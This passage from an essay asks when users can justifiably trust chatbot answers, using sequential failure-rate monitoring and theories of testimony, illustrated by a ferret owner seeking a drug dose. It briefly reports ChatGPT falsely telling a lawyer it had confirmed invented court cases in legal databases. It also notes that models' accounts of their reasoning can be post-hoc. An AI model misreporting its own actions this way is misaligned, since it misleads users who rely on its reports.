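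The score behaves like a gambler's money. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, so the game is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20. So the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the tester watches. If the rate stays below 1%, the game is unfavourable and a false alarm is even less likely. Unlike the testers in the earlier examples, she doesn't have to decide in advance how many outputs to check.

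| Outputs checked | Failures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 23 (alarm) |
| 100 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 230 | 7 | 23 (alarm) |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0001 |

Three failures in the first ten outputs are enough to trigger the alarm. If the true failure rate is 3% from the start, the score typically takes about 230 checked outputs to reach 20. The average number is somewhat higher, because only a failure can bring the score to 20, and it usually overshoots.

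The failure rate may be above 1% even if no alarm has sounded. At a true rate of 2%, the score rises so slowly that the alarm takes around 1,500 outputs to sound. Between 1% and about 1.8%, the score tends to fall, so the alarm may never sound.

A long good record can also delay the alarm. Suppose the chatbot fails ten times in its first 1,000 checked outputs, which brings the score down to 0.0001, and an update then raises its failure rate to 3%. The score then takes about 930 more outputs to reach 20. Engineers can avoid this delay by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The test then detects late changes much faster, but it loses the 5% guarantee and will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

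### Where continued checking breaks down

The test works only as fast as someone can find out which answers were right. If a pet's reaction to a drug takes 30 days to become clear, and the chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, it will give another 300,000 before the tester can count the first failure. Nobody ever learns whether some answers were right. If users report only the mistakes they notice, the checked outputs are no longer a random sample, and the 5% guarantee no longer applies to the system as a whole.

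Sampled checks take too long when failures are rare. Detecting a rise from one failure in 100,000 outputs to three would require checking about 230,000 outputs, a thousand times as many as in the example. At five minutes each, one expert would need nearly ten working years to check them, and the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

People also suffer harm before the alarm goes off. If the tester checks 1% of outputs, the chatbot will have given about 23,000 answers by the time she has checked 230. At a failure rate of 3%, about 690 of those answers were wrong, compared with 230 at the 1% rate she was prepared to accept. That may be tolerable for recipes, but even one failure may be too many for a system that can cause a fatal accident.

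### Monitoring and advance claims

Monitoring justifies trusting the system for as long as the checks go well, and withdrawing that trust in time to prevent some of the harm if they start to go badly. It does not justify claiming at release that the system will be reliable throughout its use. That claim needs reasons to think that nothing relevant will change, or that any change will be harmless.

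Statisticians can make claims about a system's future reliability if they assume stability. For example, the formula that Salako and Muhammad use to predict future success treats the failure probability as unknown but the same from one demand to the next. That assumption fits a protection system that runs unchanged code on a stable range of inputs much better than it fits a chatbot.

A test supports a much weaker claim about later reliability if the system may change after testing. Suppose a developer is certain that a chatbot's failure rate is below 1% today and plans to update it every month. If each update has an independent 5% chance of pushing the rate above 1%, the chance that none of the next 12 updates will do so is about 54%. The developer can't get the 5% figure from the original test, however many questions it contained. It would have to come from experience with earlier updates,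 which is useful only if future updates resemble them.

Engineers have adapted their safety arguments to this problem. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Dong and colleagues propose continuously monitoring the key quantities in their reliability model, in line with other engineers' "dynamic assurance cases". Their model depends on the operational profile, so a shift in what users ask is one warning sign. Detecting such a shift takes little work because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

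Withdrawing an AI system protects future users, so the value of withdrawing it depends on how much harm they can still avoid. A company that uses a chatbot to draft thousands of letters can stop after a bad week and correct most of them. The ferret's owner has one animal and one dose to give, so a warning next month would come too late to help her.

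## Trusting particular outputs without a general argument

The ferret's owner has one dose to give, so she needs one answer to be right today, even if the chatbot is wrong about other things or becomes unreliable by next year. Philosophers who reject global reductionism have had to explain how a hearer can be justified in believing a single report when nobody has shown that the source is generally reliable. If one of their explanations also applies to chatbots, she doesn't need the inference from 300 checked answers.

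These explanations were developed to apply to human speakers, and a chatbot may not be a speaker. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes treating AI systems as if they were people giving testimony in order to answer a particular question, without claiming that the systems have intentions. He bases the method on the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of how scientists reason from analogies. On this method, an argument for trusting people supports trusting a chatbot only if the chatbot shares the human feature the argument depends on.

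### Judging the source on this occasion

*The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) applies Fricker's local reductionism to chatbots. On Fricker's account, the hearer judges one speaker on one matter. A speaker is trustworthy on a point if she is sincere and competent. She is competent if the point would be true if she sincerely asserted it. The hearer judges this by looking for the best explanation of why she said it. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, the hearer considers whether she is joking, mistaken or right, and believes her only if sincerity and competence best explain her report.

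This account avoids the main objections to the global view. The hearer doesn't have to treat testimony as a single category or confirm a fair sample of it, and the ferret's owner doesn't have to know how well the chatbot answers history questions.

DuVall argues that the user would still struggle to explain the chatbot's answer. The chatbot has no evident reason to lie or to tell the truth, she can't watch its face or hear its tone, and it will answer whether or not it has good information. Even if it were sincere and competent, she couldn't tell, so DuVall concludes that it can't be a credible ordinary testifier on Fricker's account.

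He may overestimate what she has lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one objection to local reductionism, that people seem to be poor at telling when a particular piece of testimony is false. If so, tone and expression never helped much. Chatbots also sometimes decline to answer, and testers could measure whether a given chatbot declines more often when it would have been wrong.

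Critics also think local reductionism is too strict for everyday life. Someone who has just arrived in a foreign country seems justified in following a stranger's directions, though she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Tim Kenyon replies that the context can supply reasons to trust the stranger. For instance, people usually know their own neighbourhood and gain little by misdirecting a visitor. The ferret's owner can look for similar reasons, such as the developer's wish to avoid bad publicity. This suggests the developer wants the answer to be right, but a developer that has never tested the chatbot on ferrets might not know if the answer were wrong.

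### How readers judge claims online

Magnus examines five methods that readers use to judge claims from sources they don't know, and he argues that chatbots frustrate all of them.

One method is to rely on authority. Magnus denies that a chatbot can be an authority, because he thinks it models how people talk but not what they are talking about. He suggests that a chatbot trained on everything people write about chess might play a decent game, then make an illegal move or tell an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. He considers an apparent counterexample, a version of GPT that learned only from records of the board game Othello and represented the state of the board internally. He replies that an ordinary chatbot has also learned from criticism of Shakespeare's *Othello*, which could influence its choice of move. His general claim now looks too strong, since Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answer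 about the pregnant patient through an internal representation of the right disease, although one good diagnosis doesn't make a model an authority on medicine.

Readers also judge outputs by their style. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but developers train language models to produce text that resembles existing writing, so a model can acquire the style without the knowledge. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the result *epistemia*, a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating a claim, and the user feels that she has an answer without having judged it.

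The content of a claim can be a reason to reject it. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea from the philosophy of science, was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Two of those names don't match the thesis's name, so a reader can see the mistake without knowing any philosophy. Plausible content is a much weaker reason to believe a chatbot, because its wording doesn't reliably separate assertions from guesses. If the chatbot gave the ferret's owner a dose meant for a dog, she would probably find it plausible.

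Another method is to consult several sources. Magnus calls this "sampling", though it doesn't involve random samples. It helps only if the sources contain different mistakes. In 2023, a judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got the reply that it had confirmed they were in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. A search of those databases would have exposed the error, but Magnus asks why anyone who will consult traditional sources needs the chatbot at all.

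#### Calibration

The remaining method, *calibration*, is the most tempting for the ferret's owner. Suppose she already knows what ferrets eat, how long they live and which vaccinations they need. She asks the chatbot about all three, gets the right answers and decides to trust it about the painkiller. Magnus notes that calibration can be stated as an inference from a source's record of right answers to its general reliability, which makes it a small version of the global reliability argument.

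He explains that this works with ordinary sources because it would be a coincidence if a source stopped being reliable exactly where the reader's own knowledge ended. A vet who is right about diet and vaccinations has studied more than the facts this owner happens to know. But a chatbot's reliability may end where the owner's knowledge does. The owner learned about ferrets from popular books and websites, and the chatbot was probably trained on much the same text, so both are likely to be weakest on subjects people have written little about.

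Testing a chatbot can also change its later answers, because the chatbot responds to the whole conversation. When Magnus opened a conversation by asking ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, it replied that it had no information. If he first asked about inductive risk, a related topic that philosophers have discussed at length, its answer could be pretty good. When he then asked about the thesis, it would write several paragraphs, which were often terrible. A reader who had tested it on inductive risk would have trusted those paragraphs.

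Magnus's examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, and a current chatbot with web search might find the handful of papers that use the name. But search wouldn't help with topics that few people have written about.

#### A smaller sample

Petruzella observes that users already adjust their trust in AI outputs according to the domain, the complexity of the task and the system's track record, much as local reductionists recommend. A record on similar questions is good evidence if it is long enough. But the owner's three right answers, even if they came from a random sample of questions about ferrets, would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 right answers out of 59, and the questions should be about medicines.

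The chatbot's statement that it is "95% sure" of an answer is useful to her only if answers with that label are right about 95% of the time on questions like hers. Checking this takes a sample of answers with that label, so testers who distinguish five levels of confidence need five samples for each kind of question. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google, cites studies in which models were overconfident and misjudged the limits of their own knowledge.

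Local reductionism therefore still requires sampling, but much less of it. Nobody can test every domain, but an animal charity could ask a chatbot 299 questions about ferret medicines, and a vet could mark the answers in about 25 hours, at five minutes each. If all the answers were right, the owner would have an excellent reason to trust the chatbot on this subject, which she couldn't have got from her own conversation with it.

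### Checking the answer itself

Verifying an output directly doesn't require knowing the system's track record. If a chatbot gives the product of two numbers, a user can do the multiplication to find out whether the answer is right, however often the chatbot gets other calculations wrong.

Mathematical proofs are a more ambitious example. In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, some with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A proof that passes is valid even if the model usually gets mathematics wrong. Readers still have to trust the checking program, which is much simpler than a language model. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, because a valid proof of a slightly different theorem would also pass.

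OpenAI acknowledged that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Readers can infer very little about those results from the success of the Lean proofs. A false theorem can't have a valid proof, so any set of proofs that passed the checker will have a perfect record, however many of the model's attempts failed. The share of attempts that passed would be better evidence, but only if the theorems chosen for formal proof were typical of the rest.

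Most checks are less strict than Lean. Let *f* be the share of the chatbot's answers that are wrong and *c* the chance that a check accepts a wrong answer. If the check accepts every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is *fc*/(*fc* + 1 − *f*).

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong among accepted, if the check never misses an error | Wrong among accepted, if it misses 1% of errors |
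|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 99% | 0% | 50% |

A user who can check an output perfectly doesn't need to know how reliable its source is. If her check is slightly imperfect, she can trust the outputs that pass it when the source is mediocre, but not when the source is nearly always wrong, so she still needs a rough idea of how often the source fails.

Checking a cited source is one of these imperfect checks. The reader has to confirm that the source exists, supports the chatbot's claim and applies to her question. A veterinary handbook might give the dose that the chatbot quotes, but for dogs. The chatbot may also have left out a source that contradicts the one it cites, and she can't discover that by following the link. If the citation passes, she is mainly trusting the handbook and has used the chatbot as a search tool.

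This also answers Magnus's question about why anyone would use a chatbot alongside traditional sources. Finding a promising answer is often harder than checking it. A chatbot that suggested a drug the owner had never heard of could save her vet an hour of reading, even if the vet rejected half its suggestions. But the owner can't check the dose by giving it to the ferret, and if she asks the vet, the vet's judgement, not the chatbot's answer, justifies giving it.

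### Trust by default

Non-reductionists hold that hearers may believe reports by default. DuVall summarises Insole's argument for this view, which starts from the premise that people gain knowledge from testimony. Either hearers can generally confirm that speakers are trustworthy, or they have a right to believe what speakers assert. They can't generally confirm it, so they must have the right. This is persuasive for human testimony because hardly anyone would give up the first premise. For chatbots, the premise would be that people gain knowledge simply by believing what a chatbot tells them, which is the point in dispute.

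#### Burge and intelligible messages

Tyler Burge's argument begins with the hearer's understanding. His *Acceptance Principle*, which Perrine, in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*, discusses, entitles a person to accept whatever she understands and receives as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Burge supports it roughly as follows:

1. If a message is intelligible and presents something as true, it appears to come from a rational source.
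2. One function of reason is to present truths, so a rational source appears to be a source of truth.
3. The hearer may therefore accept the message unless she has reason to doubt it.

One objection to the second step is that liars are rational too. Burge replies that lying serves a speaker's particular interests, while presenting truths is part of the general purpose of reason. A hearer may therefore presume that a message is true until something suggests otherwise.

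The first step is the weak point for chatbots. Developers train a model on human writing until it produces intelligible text, which it could do even if much of that text was false. A defender of Burge might answer that rational people wrote the training text, so their knowledge reaches the user indirectly, as it does through a library.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) sets a condition on this defence. A model trained on text inherits what people have reported without gaining the standing of a testifier, and these reports support its outputs only if the corrections that made them more accurate survive data selection and training. The paper predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice better than details such as who said something, where it came from and what counted against it. A chatbot might therefore write about doses the way vets do but omit the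 warning that a particular dose is only for dogs.

#### Coady and interpretation

Coady, who argued that most checks of testimony are circular, also argued that testimony could not be wholly unreliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this argument Davidsonian, after Donald Davidson, who held that interpreters can't understand speakers without taking most of the speakers' beliefs to be true. Coady imagines Martians whose reports bear no relation to the facts. A visitor trying to learn their language by matching their words to the things around them would find no pattern, so he could not translate their utterances and would have no grounds for calling them reports. Coady concludes that when people understand one another's reports, those reports must match the facts reasonably often.

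This is a problem for reductionists if a hearer has to assume that speakers are truthful before she can understand them, because she then can't use what they say to test whether they are truthful. Shogenji replies, much as he did to the charge of circularity, that she can test a translation and the speakers' truthfulness together, as one hypothesis. Coady's argument then helps reductionists, because a hearer's success in understanding people is evidence that they are often right.

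The argument doesn't carry over to chatbots, because they write in languages whose meanings people had already settled. If a programmer inserted "not" into every sentence of a reliable encyclopedia, most of the sentences would become false, but readers would still understand them. Being able to understand a chatbot's answers therefore shows only that the chatbot uses words in familiar ways.

#### Wider and narrower principles

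Some non-reductionist principles are broad enough to cover chatbots. In *Liberal Fundamentalism and its Rivals*, Graham defends the principle that if a seeming speaker seems to present something as true, and a person seems to understand it, she thereby has some justification for believing it. A chatbot is at least a seeming speaker, so the principle apparently applies to its users.

The justification may be slight. Graham defends a weak version of the principle, on which the justification can fall short of what a belief needs even when there is no reason for doubt. He also thinks that a justified belief has to aim at the truth in the proper way but doesn't have to be likely to be true, so a person whom an evil demon constantly deceives can still have justified beliefs. The ferret's owner could be justified in this sense and still poison her ferret.

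Other philosophers give more weight to what the source is. Fricker (2023), in *Real and Fake Testimony*, argues that Siri and ChatGPT only mimic intentional acts of communication, and asks how far this affects what people can learn from them. According to *AI assertion*, an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing things and other agents can sanction it. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

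If a veterinary clinic offered the chatbot to its clients and took responsibility for its advice, the clinic would have a strong motive to check that advice. The ferret's owner would then have a better reason to trust it, though it could still be wrong. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) points out that claims about speakers don't settle the debate over reductionism, which is about what hearers need. Even a chatbot that could make genuine assertions might not deserve belief by default.

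### The alien diary

The standard objection to default trust is that it allows gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines a man, Sam, who sees an alien drop a book in a forest. It looks like a diary in English, and the first page says that tigers have eaten some of the alien's companions. Sam has no evidence against this, so a non-reductionist seems committed to allowing the belief. Lackey thinks the belief would be irrational, because the aliens might consider deception normal, their language might look like English but use the word "not" to affirm things, or their diaries might be what people on Earth call science fiction.

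The last possibility has a close parallel for chatbots. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* describes Ruyant's proposal to treat chatbot outputs as props in a game of make-believe. Ruyant limits the proposal to systems that don't learn directly from the world, and he accepts that the text becomes news or scientific prose when people adopt it as their own. Until then, on his view, a user who believes the text makes much the same mistake as a reader who takes a novel for a diary.

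Perrine replies that non-reductionists don't have to say that Sam is justified in believing the diary. Like most adults, Sam knows many ways testimony can go wrong. He also knows that the strangest of these hardly ever happen with human speakers, but he doesn't know this about aliens. What he knows about testimony, together with his awareness that the source is radically new, should make him doubt the diary. Philosophers call this kind of reason for doubt a *defeater*.

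Perrine denies that this means Sam needed evidence of reliability all along, and he varies the story to show why. He thinks Sam could learn about the tigers from the same diary if he found it without seeing the alien and assumed that a human wrote it. A four-year-old who did see the alien could learn about them too, because he doesn't know how testimony goes wrong. In every version, the person reading the diary lacks evidence about aliens, so that lack alone can't be what defeats the belief of the adult who saw the alien.

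Applied to chatbots, the reply oddly implies that an adult who knows she is using an unfamiliar kind of system should hesitate, while someone who reads the same text under a human byline, or a child who has never heard of chatbots, may be entitled to believe it. Perrine accepts that people who know more about testimony have to meet higher standards. Applying different standards may be a fair way to assess readers, but it is poor advice for avoiding errors, because the text is equally likely to be wrong whoever reads it.

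#### When error rates are known

Few adults who use chatbots regularly can still treat them as wholly unfamiliar. A non-reductionist can therefore let known error rates override default trust, which makes sampled checks relevant again. In the broadcasters' 2025 study, 20% of answers about the news had major accuracy errors. Someone who knows this has a reason to doubt a similar answer from one of the same assistants.

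It is less clear whether she should also doubt a newer chatbot's answer about ferrets. Evidence of failure is no easier to extend across domains and versions than evidence of success. But raising a serious doubt takes less evidence than removing one, so a modest sample can undermine default trust in a chatbot much more easily than it can establish that the chatbot is reliable. Once a user has good reason for doubt, she needs positive evidence to overcome it, and a non-reductionist then asks her for much the same evidence as a reductionist does.

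Some non-reductionists, including Goldberg and Henderson, add that hearers must stay alert for signs of unreliability. DuVall thinks users are badly placed to do this with a chatbot. He also suggests that knowing how a chatbot works might always count against trusting it, because choosing words by probability doesn't seem like a trustworthy process. This goes too far, since a description of a person's neurons wouldn't sound trustworthy either. Trust should depend on how often the process leads to wrong answers, and finding that out takes testing.

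### Reasons from the hearer, reliability from the source

Hybrid views set requirements for both the hearer and the source. On Lackey's view, the hearer needs some reasons of her own, but they can be weaker than reductionists usually demand, because the source must also actually be reliable. DuVall lists six conditions that Lackey places on knowledge from testimony. The table's second column applies them to the ferret's owner, and the third shows who can best check whether each one holds.

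| Lackey's condition | For the ferret's owner | Who can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The hearer believes the report because of its content | She understands the answer and believes it for that reason | The owner |
| The report is reliable or otherwise tends towards the truth | The chatbot is usually right on questions like hers | The developer or an outside tester |
| The hearer is a reliable recipient of testimony | She would notice a contradiction or an absurd dose | The owner, in part |
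| The environment is suitable for receiving reliable reports | A right answer would not be a lucky exception | The developer or an outside tester |
| No reason for doubt remains unanswered | Nothing she knows or should know undermines the answer | The owner, if test results are public |
| The hearer has positive reasons to accept the report | For example, good results on similar questions | Both |

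DuVall thinks chatbots fail the fourth condition. In one of Lackey's examples, a visitor called Marvin asks Alfred which city he is in, and Alfred correctly answers "Smithville". Everyone else in the city would have lied, so Marvin got the right answer by luck and doesn't gain knowledge. DuVall argues that chatbots have been so unreliable on so many topics that someone who gets a right answer from one is in Marvin's position.

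The comparison suits a chatbot that is usually wrong about ferret medicines, but not one that is right about them 999 times in 1,000. DuVall cites studies from 2023 to 2025, and a newer system could be either. To tell which, we would need to know its failure rate on the relevant kind of question. The condition therefore doesn't rule out chatbots in general, but under it the owner's knowledge depends on a fact she can't observe.

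Reliability may not be enough either. DuVall finds that a chatbot could in principle meet eight of eleven criteria for a credible expert, including a good track record and consistency, and yet fail as an ordinary testifier on all three kinds of view. To explain this tension, he imagines two laboratories that make equally accurate predictions, one by careful research and the other by consulting a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives random answers. He thinks we should trust the first laboratory more, and perhaps not trust the second at all. A simpler reason to distrust the toy is that everyone knows how it works and would expect its luck to end. People know much less about why a chatbot is right, so a long record of success on randomly chosen questions should count for more with a chatbot than with the toy.

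On a hybrid view, users have to do only a modest amount. The ferret's owner should have some reason to think the chatbot is suitable for her question, look for published failures on similar questions, and check more carefully because a mistake could be fatal. Developers have to do much more, because only the chatbot's actual reliability can make up for the weakness of her reasons.

Marchal and colleagues, who work for a major developer, propose standards of this kind. They want systems to meet agreed levels of competence in each domain before wide release, in tests supervised by experts. They also want continuing tests of whether a system's knowledge stays up to date. A system should also be able to provide an audit trail of its evidence and methods, and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. They warn that the accounts current models give of their reasoning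 can be plausible explanations for answers already reached, so a trail is useful only if it is faithful to how the system reached its answer or if someone can check its claims independently.

A good trail would show the ferret's owner which study the dose came from, which species the study covered and the level of kidney function below which the dose is unsafe. Her vet could then look up the study and test the ferret's kidneys before anyone gave the drug.
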